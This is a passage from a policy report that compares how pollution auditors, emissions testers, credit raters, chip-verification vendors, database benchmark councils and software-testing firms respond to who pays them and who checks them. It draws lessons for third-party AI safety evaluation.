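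- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

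Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the 240 plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept the dust in their chimney smoke within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

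The reform cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms audited both groups of plants at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the reformed plants. So the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms, because the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer. Auditors still did not always report truthfully. At the reformed plants, 39% of their dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

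Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom closed or threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

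Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The trial had too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that any part would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, even with some re-checks. Auditors who got higher pay but no re-checks could keep the money. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid the old price could not afford the sampling.

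Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, although the researchers had no randomly chosen group that went without it.

### Emissions tests and the effect of competitors

The Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the auditor, but it did not vary the number of competitors. New York State's vehicle emissions tests come closer to showing the effect of competition. Private garages and dealers did the testing, and the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations could therefore compete on how easily they passed a car, but not on price.

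Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival seemed to matter about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimate that over the four years, stations passed at least 39,000 cars that they would have failed without nearby rivals, compared with about two million recorded failures.

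The researchers infer cheating from where competition raised pass rates and where it didn't; they did not observe it directly. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were other stations nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

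The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some indicators that show whether the car's computer has had time to check the engine. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two of these indicators unset, but allowed newer cars only one, which made erasing the codes a less reliable way to cheat. Each extra rival station raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, but made almost no difference for the newer ones. Newer cars differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. The result is still encouraging for efforts to standardize tests, because competition seems to have done little harm where the procedure left less room to cheat, even though the stations and fees were the same.

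Stations in their first year responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did. AI certification also has many new firms that need customers. Unlike the stations, these firms can cut their prices, so they have another way to win business.

The garage findings complicate the earlier argument that a diversified firm has more to lose from a scandal. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and garages wanted owners back mainly for repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, far more than the test fee. Selling other services makes a tester stricter only if the customers who buy them want strict tests. A consultancy that red-teams a developer's model while hoping to sell that developer other services is in much the same position as the garages.

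Stations also choose where to open, and the places they choose may differ in ways the data do not capture. Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition caused the higher pass rates, but their comparisons rule out many of the obvious alternative explanations.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating is a forecast, so it can be checked, though more slowly, against which borrowers eventually default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. The share of corporate bond ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, then rose from less than a tenth in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It rose much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

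The older agencies rated companies about a fifth of a step higher where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, which is like moving one company in five up from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. The ratings also became less informative about bond prices and defaults as Fitch's share rose. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as the safer "investment grade", compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

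Selective reporting is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't block a rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think instead that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave the agencies less reason to protect theirs.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. If Fitch happened to grow fastest in industries where companies were becoming safer for reasons that don't appear in their accounts, ratings there would rise even if no agency had become more lenient. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such explanations, for example by predicting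 Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone. The disagreement makes credit ratings weaker evidence than the emissions tests, which had the fleet stations as a comparison.

The evidence from ratings of governments' debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have rated leniently to win business.

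Competition sometimes improves ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market with only one rating agency. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had good effects among stock analysts. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and they soon find out whether a forecast was right. A corporate bond, by contrast, may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating, and the company that issued it pays for that rating.

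### Who pays, who inspects and who applies

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from foreign factories often hire auditors to look for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records from one of the largest of these auditing firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid.

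Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so this result cannot be explained simply by better-run factories paying for their own audits. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record of violations did not influence the choice.

The number of violations reported also depended on who was on the audit team, even though the auditors worked for one company and answered the same yes-or-no questions about each factory. Teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when they had less experience or training, and when they were all men. AI evaluators using the same checklist could likewise report different findings.

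Nobody re-inspected these factories, so the study shows that audits differed but not which were right. A returning auditor might find fewer problems because the factory has fixed some of them, although Short and colleagues allowed for the number of earlier audits. They also mention an audit that was badly wrong, at a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a standard that forbids both.

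A certificate can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), checked websites that displayed trust seals against separate data on which sites were safe to use. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, which did little to verify them, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy.

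The likely reason is that a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a trusted site does. Well-informed buyers would treat such a seal as a warning, but a shopper who sees it on one site can't easily learn what the other sites with it are like. The same could happen with certificates for AI agents if the companies most eager to buy them are those whose products have the most trouble passing customers' own checks.

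### Inspecting the inspectors

If paid inspectors are lenient because nobody checks them, a government could check them without changing how they are paid. The Gujarat data offer some support for this. Auditors did not expect re-checks at plants outside the reform. After the colleges re-checked one of an audit firm's plants in this group, the firm's reports on the group became more accurate, even though the plants still chose and paid it. The firm's reports on the reformed plants, where re-checks were already routine, did not change. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative because they did not choose all of the re-checked plants at random.

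They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. Regulators seem to have had some effect on credit-rating agencies too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings for market share when regulators put more pressure on them.

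The largest test of this idea is in American accounting. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had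 not differed in this way before inspections began.

The result suggests that the threat of inspection can make auditors stricter even if their clients still pay them. But these measures of quality are indirect, because an auditor can issue more warnings to protect itself from criticism, and some may be unnecessary.

New York's emissions tests show the limits of oversight. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing stations, with at least one at every station. It used these audits and customers' complaints to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Pass rates were still higher where stations faced more competition. Stations might have been far more lenient without the audits, but licensing and yearly audits evidently did not make them all strict. Hadfield's proposal to license private AI regulators also relies on the government noticing when one of them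 is lenient with its clients.

### What carries over to AI

An AI model is in one respect easier to re-check than a chimney's emissions, because a developer can keep a fixed copy and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The model's answers may vary between attempts, but the team can repeat each question until the average is stable. Such a re-check would probably reveal whether an evaluator had invented its results or skipped half of the questions.

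However, an AI evaluator can be lenient without falsifying results. The law in Gujarat specified which pollutants to measure and the limit for each, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to write down a false number. An AI evaluator often chooses its own test setup, so it can please a developer by asking a few plain questions and accurately reporting that the model refused them all. A second team that repeats this test will get the same result. To expose the leniency, it would have to design a harder test and persuade people that the harder test was the fair one.

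This weakens the deterrent that worked in Gujarat. In the earlier example, honesty was more profitable for an evaluator as long as the chance of exposure was above about 6%. If a government re-checks one report in five and recognises every lenient report it re-checks, the chance is 20%, so honesty is more profitable. If it recognises only one lenient report in four, the chance falls to 5% and leniency becomes more profitable. More re-checks would help, and so would an agreed method, because an evaluator that departed from it would be easier to catch.

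Customers' experience with ordinary products could eventually show whether certifiers' judgments were accurate. Becker and Milbourn judged credit ratings by later defaults, and an insurer could similarly judge AI certifiers by comparing how often the chatbots they certified gave harmful answers or led to claims. This method needs many similar products and failures common enough to count, so it can't be used to check tests of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers could plant known faults in a model and check whether evaluators find them, but this wouldn't show whether evaluators would find dangers nobody has thought of.

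Random assignment would be practical for the many firms that test chatbots and other products built on someone else's model. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of its trial and 34 in the second, and the UK has hundreds of AI assurance suppliers. Random assignment would be harder for frontier models, because there are only a handful of evaluators, they have different specialities, and a developer has to trust whichever one it lets in. A pool to fund these evaluators would copy one part of the Gujarat package, but the most agreeable evaluator would still have an advantage if developers could choose which one to admit.

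The studies also conflict on how long an evaluator should stay with one developer. The factory audits suggest that a returning inspector finds less. But Duflo and colleagues point out that longer assignments may make sense in complex work such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books. Evaluating a frontier developer from the inside is surely complex too. One compromise would be to let evaluators stay for several years and have a team with no ties to the developer re-check some of their findings, provided the developer gives that team the same access.

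Even an accurate report may not make a model safer. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a high reading could get them shut down, while plants slightly over the limit had less to fear and changed little. A developer that can release its model whatever the evaluator finds is more like the plants slightly over the limit, unless customers, insurers or the public punish it for a bad report.

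## Two industries where rival vendors agreed on a shared method

Even honest evaluators can produce results that can't be compared. Vendors of chip-verification software and of database systems both had this problem, and in each industry competitors eventually wrote common rules. The chip-verification vendors took about nine years. The database vendors formed a council and published a common test fifteen months later, then spent several years stopping one another from gaming it.

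### What a testbench is

If the first batch of a chip has a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and pay for another expensive manufacturing run, which engineers call a respin. So before manufacturing, engineers simulate the design in software and try to make it fail. They write a program called a testbench to do this.

Suppose the design is a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The testbench therefore picks inputs at random, within limits that the engineers set. A driver turns each pair of numbers into signals on the simulated circuit's pins, and a monitor turns the output signals back into numbers. A checker compares the circuit's answer with the right one. The testbench also records coverage, meaning which of the situations the engineers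 care about have come up so far, such as a sum too large to fit in 32 bits. Aynsley's *Easier UVM for Functional Verification by Mainstream Users* describes testbenches for real chips in much the same terms.

A real chip has many connections to the outside world, and each needs its own driver, monitor and checker. Companies often buy these ready-made as "verification components". A chip with an Ethernet port and a PCI port might need two suppliers' components, which have to work together in one testbench.

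### From one company's rules to three rival libraries

In 2000 a start-up called Verisity was selling Specman, a tool for building testbenches in a language called e. Mike Stellfox (2010), in *UVM – 10 Years in the Making*, recalls from his time there that every engineer developed a personal style, and that hardly anyone except the author could understand the resulting code. In September 2002 Verisity announced the e Reuse Methodology (eRM), a set of rules for naming, coding, error messages and the way components fit together. Suppliers had to include a completed checklist in any component they described as compliant. According to Verisity (2002), the rules were free to Specman customers. Giving them away made commercial sense because each new compatible component made the paid tool more useful.

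Cadence, one of the three big makers of chip-design software, bought Verisity in April 2005 for about $315 million (Cadence, 2005). By then engineers were taking an interest in SystemVerilog, a newer language that several companies' tools could run, and Cadence adapted Verisity's rules to it. The other two big vendors, Mentor Graphics and Synopsys, developed their own libraries of ready-written code for building the parts of a testbench. All three libraries used SystemVerilog, but a component built on one could not be used in a testbench built on another without extra work.

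| Date | Method | Who developed it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | eRM | Verisity | Cadence adapted it to make URM |
| From 2005 | VMM | Synopsys, with the chip designer ARM | Part of it went into UVM |
| 2006 | URM | Cadence | Merged into OVM |
| By 2007 | AVM | Mentor | Merged into OVM |
| 2008 | OVM | Cadence and Mentor | Became the basis of UVM |
| 2011 | UVM 1.0 | Accellera, a standards body | Became an IEEE standard in 2017 |

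Synopsys had the most influential method in 2007, and its rivals Cadence and Mentor worked together to catch up. In *UVM Is Now IEEE 1800.2 and There's a Ten-Year Story to That*, McLellan (2017) recounts from inside Cadence how Stan Krolikoski, who had recently rejoined the company, met Mentor's Dennis Brophy in a restaurant, where they sketched a common method on a napkin. Krolikoski's colleagues were unhappy to learn that they would be developing a product with a competitor and giving it away, but Verisity's former chief executive, by then at Cadence, supported the idea. According to SemiWiki's *Happy Birthday UVM!* (2021), the two companies worked out the details during a week in a hotel room.

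Cadence and Mentor Graphics (2007) announced the Open Verification Methodology (OVM) in August and released it in January 2008 under a licence that let anyone use and redistribute it. They did not invite Synopsys to join. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys was not invited to join SystemVerilog OVM initiative* (2007) reports Cadence and Mentor executives' claim that two-thirds of the market would support the new method. OVM ran on both companies' simulators, the programs that execute a testbench. In the forum thread *OVM/VMM war ending?*, Mentor's representative complained that VMM still tied its users to Synopsys's tools, but Mentor competed with Synopsys and had an interest in saying so.

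### How customers forced a merger

Accellera, whose members include chip companies as well as tool vendors, formed a committee on the problem in May 2008. In *Accellera at DAC*, the three vendors' standards managers, Krolikoski, Brophy and Trivedi (2010), credit leading users with setting it up. The committee started with a guide to using OVM and VMM components in the same testbench, which Accellera (2009) approved. The guide helped customers who had both kinds of components, but the industry still had to maintain two libraries.

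Customers wanted a standard. McLellan writes that a few major semiconductor companies told the vendors, in effect, "You will make it a standard." An unsigned article about Accellera's plans, posted on a blog in 2011, says that Intel did the prodding and that the committee voted to start work at the end of a fiscal quarter, when vendors pay close attention to licence renewals. The timing may have been a coincidence, and this is one anonymous account. Still, a large chip company could credibly threaten to move some of its spending to either of the other two vendors.

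In December 2009 the committee chose OVM as its starting point, then argued about which version to use. Mentor's Tom Fitzpatrick recalls in *On Committees and Motivations* (2010) that other members shouted him down when he proposed a newer release with two features the committee had been discussing. A few months later they approved an even newer one by a wide margin, and he wondered whether the original objections had been technical at all. Mentor had built OVM with Cadence, but it joined Synopsys in proposing code for handling a chip's registers (its small internal stores of data and settings). The committee picked their version in September 2010, according to Siemens' *Accellera VIP-TSC Selects RAL for UVM 1.0 Register Package*.

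Accellera approved version 1.0 of the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM) on 21 February 2011. A committee co-chair told Accellera (2011) that 18 companies had worked on it. Company politics probably affected some details. A veteran of several such committees writes in *Perspectives on Developing EDA Standards* (2016) that members occasionally have to vote as their employers want, whatever they think of the technical case. But the employers also pay the engineers who write the standard.

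### What the vendors gave up and what they kept

Cadence and Mentor gave their joint library to everyone, including Synopsys, the competitor they had left out. Synopsys conceded more because it had to accept its rivals' library as the base, although the final version included its register code. All three companies lost a way to keep customers from leaving.

The vendors all kept their simulators. Chip companies still needed one to run a UVM testbench, but they could now take the same testbench to another vendor. The vendors also kept selling verification components, and McLellan says they now compete on those instead of on the format. Farrell and Simcoe's work would predict this, because a free library made each vendor's paid products more useful.

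Despite its name, UVM is closer to a format standard than to a method standard. It specifies how the parts of a testbench connect, the order in which they start and run, and how an engineer can replace one part without rewriting the rest. The engineer still decides which inputs to try, what to check for and how much coverage is enough, so two teams could test the same chip with UVM and find different faults. UVM also has no pass mark, so a company can follow it faithfully and still send a badly tested design to the factory.

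### Wide adoption, then fewer working chips

UVM spread quickly. SemiWiki reports that by 2021 almost 80% of projects designing ASICs (chips made for a particular use) and half of those using FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture) had adopted it. Most of the ASIC teams that kept older methods said they had no time to change something that worked. Suppliers of verification components had less choice because their customers demanded UVM support. The chip company AMD said in Accellera's collection of endorsements that UVM made it easier to reuse tests, buy affordable components and hire experienced engineers.

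It is less clear that chips got better. Siemens, which now owns Mentor, commissions a regular survey from Wilson Research Group that asks engineers whether their chip worked well enough for production after its first manufacturing run. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5% said yes, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, as saying that the figure had historically been around 30%.

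According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and has used a supplier of screened participants since 2024, so the older and newer results are not directly comparable. A drop from 32% in 2020 to 14% in 2024, which Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* calls unprecedented, could therefore be partly due to a change in who answered. But the figure had already fallen to 24% in the round before the change, and the latest fall came between two rounds that recruited in the same way, so there has probably been some real decline.

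The size of the latest fall is less certain. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) sampled 320 people working on ASICs and similar chips, so 5% is about 16 people if everyone answered the question. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 14.4% to 5% in samples of this size, but a change in the kinds of projects sampled might explain some of it. The 2026 round had particularly many participants designing processors and AI accelerators, which are hard chips to get right.

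Siemens also has an interest in the result, because it sells verification tools and benefits if customers think verification is becoming harder. It wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson carried out the survey, according to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). But Siemens had the same interest in 2024, so this doesn't easily explain the fall since then.

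The survey figures don't show that UVM failed, because they don't compare similar chips tested with and without it. UVM spread through the industry during the 2010s while first-time success stayed near 30%. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, also from Verification Academy, suggests that better methods had roughly kept up with harder designs until then. Car makers, cloud companies and other newcomers have also begun designing their own chips, and Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports an especially pronounced decline in first-time success among them.

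Chips have changed, too. More of them contain several processors running complicated software, and engineers now report faults involving firmware, security and power as well as ordinary logic errors. UVM works best on one block of a chip at a time. Fitzpatrick, who helped write it, told SemiWiki that it doesn't handle running software well. Foster cautions that the survey doesn't establish which change caused the decline.

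The history shows that an industry can agree on how to build tests and still miss more faults as its products change. AI evaluators could have the same trouble sooner. Even if many vendors adopt a benchmark of single questions and answers, a buyer can learn little from it about an agent that spends hours using other software.

### Database companies and the race for speed

In the 1980s banks and shops began handling transactions on live computer systems, and vendors competed over whose database could process the most per second. Many quoted results from TP1, a test that had started inside IBM. TP1 left out the network and the time people take at a terminal, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised the testing. Shanley (1998) writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that the press and customers put little faith in the claims, and that vendors felt their competitors were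 ruining everyone's credibility.

The computer scientist Jim Gray proposed a better test in 1985, in an article he published anonymously with 24 contributors. The test simulated a bank with 1,000 branches and 10 million accounts handling 100 transactions a second, 95% of them in under a second. A vendor that claimed ten times the speed had to use a database ten times as large, so it couldn't cheat by shrinking the data to fit in the computer's memory. Vendors also had to publish what the whole system cost. They liked the idea, but Shanley says they often deleted key requirements to improve their results.

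In August 1988 an industry analyst, Omri Serlin, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). It published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. TPC-A was somewhat easier than Gray's test, since only 90% of transactions had to finish in under two seconds. But every vendor now had to follow the same rules and publish a full disclosure report with all the test data. Rivals read these reports and complained about what they found, so the council set up a board to investigate the complaints. If the council agreed that a result seriously broke the rules, it removed the result from the official list. It also began policing advertisements and could fine members for major violations.

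Members sometimes chose the easier test. Some wanted a second benchmark that left out the network and terminals, as TP1 had done. Others objected that it would produce artificially high speeds at artificially low prices. The supporters, who included database companies and server makers, won, and the council published the benchmark as TPC-B in 1990. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sponsors look for a friendly standards body, but here they could get a friendlier test from the body they already belonged to.

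The council's biggest scandal came in 1993, when a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to raise its TPC-A scores. The firm said ordinary customers wouldn't use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which was largely true, because they didn't forbid "benchmark specials", features tuned to the test. The council never ruled on whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special, but it banned features whose main purpose was to improve test results without helping real users. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 and never tested the option against the new rule.

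The council had recommended independent audits from the start, and in 1993 it began requiring an auditor it had certified to approve each result before the vendor could publish it. Shanley, who wrote the history for the council, says this stopped most bad results from being published. But DeWitt and Levine (2008), in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, say that rumours of benchmark specials were still common fifteen years later and that customers could essentially never reproduce the vendors' results. Most big database vendors' licences also forbade publishing benchmarks without permission, so buyers had few independent tests to consult.

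The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions a second and the best ever was 3,692, about 112 times as many. Shanley accepts that real performance improved much less than that. The hardware and software did get faster, but scores also rose because the first entrants had barely tuned their systems and vendors learned from one another how to do well on the test. The Four Hundred (2004), a computing newsletter, reports that some of the worst gaming of the council's next transaction benchmark, TPC-C, involved the prices that vendors quoted for their equipment.

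The common test also drew effort away from what it left out. DeWitt and Levine write that for ten years the main vendors focused on simple bank transactions and mostly neglected the complex queries companies use to analyse their data. A specialist, Teradata, came to dominate the market for very large collections of such data. If AI developers competed on one safety score, they might similarly neglect the dangers it didn't measure, and there may be no specialist to sell what was missing.

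### Would AI safety testing meet the same conditions?

Chip vendors agreed partly because a few large customers wanted the same thing and could buy elsewhere. Customer pressure explains the database vendors' agreement less well, since they had many customers and agreed mainly because they were tired of each other's claims. Still, their council started with only eight companies. Most of the AI evaluation market is more scattered than either industry, and a hospital or a carmaker with an unusual product can't dictate terms to hundreds of suppliers. A group of large banks or a government might be able to, by refusing to buy AI systems unless the test records came in a common format.

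Frontier developers and evaluators are few enough to meet in one room, so they might agree on a method quite fast. But the most powerful customers would be the companies being tested. Intel had good reason to want tests that found its mistakes. A frontier developer may want that too, but it also wants to release its model, and when the two aims conflict, a common method that every developer can pass is attractive.

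It also helped that chip and database engineers could usually recognise a wrong answer. An adding circuit that makes 2 + 2 equal 5 is faulty whichever company tests it. The database council required systems to keep their records correct after a crash, and DeWitt and Levine say these tests uncovered countless bugs, even in mature products. When one vendor pressed for a looser rule on how simultaneous transactions could interfere, Gray argued at a meeting that it would permit incorrect results. He won, partly because he was the leading authority on the subject.

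Some AI failures are nearly as clear. An agent has failed if it deletes a file its user told it to keep, and a chatbot has failed if it gives one customer's account number to another. Vendors could probably agree on tests for these fairly soon. They would find it harder to agree on whether a vague recipe for poison gas counts as dangerous, or on how much help a model would have to give a terrorist before its developer should withhold the model. No specification lists the right answers, and few people have authority like Gray's to settle the argument.

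The strongest reason to expect rigorous testing is that the buyer pays for the failures a test misses. A chip company that skimps on its testbench may have to pay for a respin, so UVM could safely leave the choice of tests to engineers. Companies that deploy chatbots also lose money when a wrong answer leads to a refund or a lost customer, so they have reason to test thoroughly with their own tools. A shared format would make this testing cheaper. Buyers push less for rigorous tests of frontier models, where, as Weil argues, much of the harm could fall on outsiders.

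In the database industry, rivals supplied some of the missing pressure by checking one another's results. They lost sales when a competitor exaggerated, and they knew enough to find how it had done so in its disclosure report. MLCommons, an industry consortium with a common benchmark, could encourage similar checking among AI developers. But developers would have much less reason to check one another unless customers chose between models on safety. They would also need to see the prompts and the test setup. Evaluators have reason to keep these private, and for some dangerous subjects, disclosing them might help attackers. Accredited auditors could examine them in confidence.

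A ban on benchmark specials would be harder to enforce in AI safety testing. Oracle's option was a distinct feature of its software, so an outsider could identify it and argue about what it was for. When a developer trains a model to refuse the kinds of questions in a safety test, the effect is spread through the model's billions of internal numbers, so there may be no separate feature to find. An auditor could write new questions on the same subjects and see whether the model still refused. But the auditor would have to keep writing them, because a developer that saw the new questions could train on those too.

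## Bug finders and testing laboratories: what buyers rewarded

A company that loses money when its product fails has good reason to want thorough tests, but the manager who chooses the testing tool may care more about a bonus or a release date. A company that needs a certificate to make a sale may care only about passing. Sellers of security tools and tests have dealt with both kinds of customer for decades.

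### What Coverity's customers wanted

A static analysis tool looks for bugs by reading a program's code without running it. For example, a program may lock a piece of data while changing it, so that nothing else can interfere, and must then unlock it. The tool follows the possible paths through the code and reports any on which the program never unlocks the data. In 2002 a group of academics began selling such a tool through a company called Coverity. The company had about 700 customers by December 2009, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues' (2010) account of building and selling the tool.

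Before buying, customers could watch Coverity's tool work on their own code. Staff typically ran it in the morning and presented the results that afternoon. Some customers planted bugs beforehand to see whether the tool would catch them, and many checked whether it found important past bugs. The easiest sale was to a team that had just suffered badly from a bug that the tool then found. During the trial, at least, finding more bugs helped Coverity win business.

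After the sale, a tool that found more bugs could anger the customer. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool reported about 2,400 errors, and the programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Bessey and colleagues observe that managers get bonuses when the chart of errors over time goes down, and the upgrade made it go up even though the code had probably improved.

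Some customers therefore never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before releasing their own software, which is when a better tool would have been most useful. This happened most often at companies that used the tool's report to decide whether a release could go ahead, because a better version made it harder for a release to pass. Large companies also tended, at least once, to install a new version, look at the results and go back to the old one.

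Coverity responded by trying to keep its results from changing by more than 5% with each new version. It also gave up randomised methods, which would have solved some difficult computing problems but could have given different answers from run to run. A 5% limit slows improvement considerably. A tool that finds 1,000 bugs in a program would need nine versions to reach 1,500. Progress could be even slower, because the limit also covered known bugs that disappeared from the results, which customers disliked even more.

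Coverity also dropped some checks because users couldn't understand them. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another. Coverity could find these errors without much difficulty but struggled to explain them to many users. Programmers often dismissed a report they didn't understand as a false alarm, and they tended to ignore the tool once false alarms exceeded about 30% of reports. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% and usually preferred reducing them to finding more bugs.

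Some of these choices were good for customers, since a bug doesn't get fixed if nobody believes the report. The furious manager also wasn't trying to deceive anyone outside the company, unlike a firm shopping for a lenient credit rating. Even so, the commercial tool fell behind the academics' research version in some respects because its buyers wanted stable, simple results.

AI evaluation platforms could face the same pressure. If a vendor adds new jailbreaks to its test, a customer's unchanged chatbot may score worse than it did last week. The vendor could reduce the confusion by running the old and new tests side by side. But an industry-wide standard for test methods would make the tests harder to improve, because vendors would have to agree on each change and adopt it together, while attackers could use new jailbreaks immediately.

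A standard that named a single tool would also miss the bugs that only other tools find. Bessey and colleagues say that one tool's findings rarely include all of another's, even when the first tool is much better. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and tool A finds 80 and tool B independently finds 40. Tool B will find about 8 of the 20 bugs that tool A missed. A buyer who sees both lists may conclude only that each tool finds some bugs, so the maker of the better tool gets less credit than it deserves.

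Bessey and colleagues warn that drawing lessons from a single data point has obvious problems. They tell the story from the seller's side and don't count how many customers behaved like the furious manager. They also report that selling the tool became much easier as more programmers learned what static analysis was for, so buyers' habits can improve. Synopsys, one of the chip-design companies that had fought over UVM, bought Coverity in 2014.

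Other buyers have paid testers extra for finding faults. According to Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, NASA hired contractors to search the code for crewed space flights and gave them a bonus for every bug. In Bova and colleagues' model, a bounty of this kind failed because it paid regulators nothing for deterring unsafe behaviour. NASA had the simpler aim of finding mistakes in its own software before launch, and it had no reason to want fewer bugs reported.

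### Antivirus laboratories and the vendors they test

A software company can try a bug finder on its own code, but few customers can test antivirus products properly, as JD Supra points out. They would need a collection of current malware and a safe place to run it. Specialist laboratories do the testing instead, and they sell testing services to the vendors whose products they compare.

Both vendors and laboratories belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit founded in 2008. Academics and reviewers can also join, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. AMTSO adopted a testing standard in May 2018. TechTarget reports that to comply, a laboratory must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed test plan before it starts, so that vendors can point out problems with the design.

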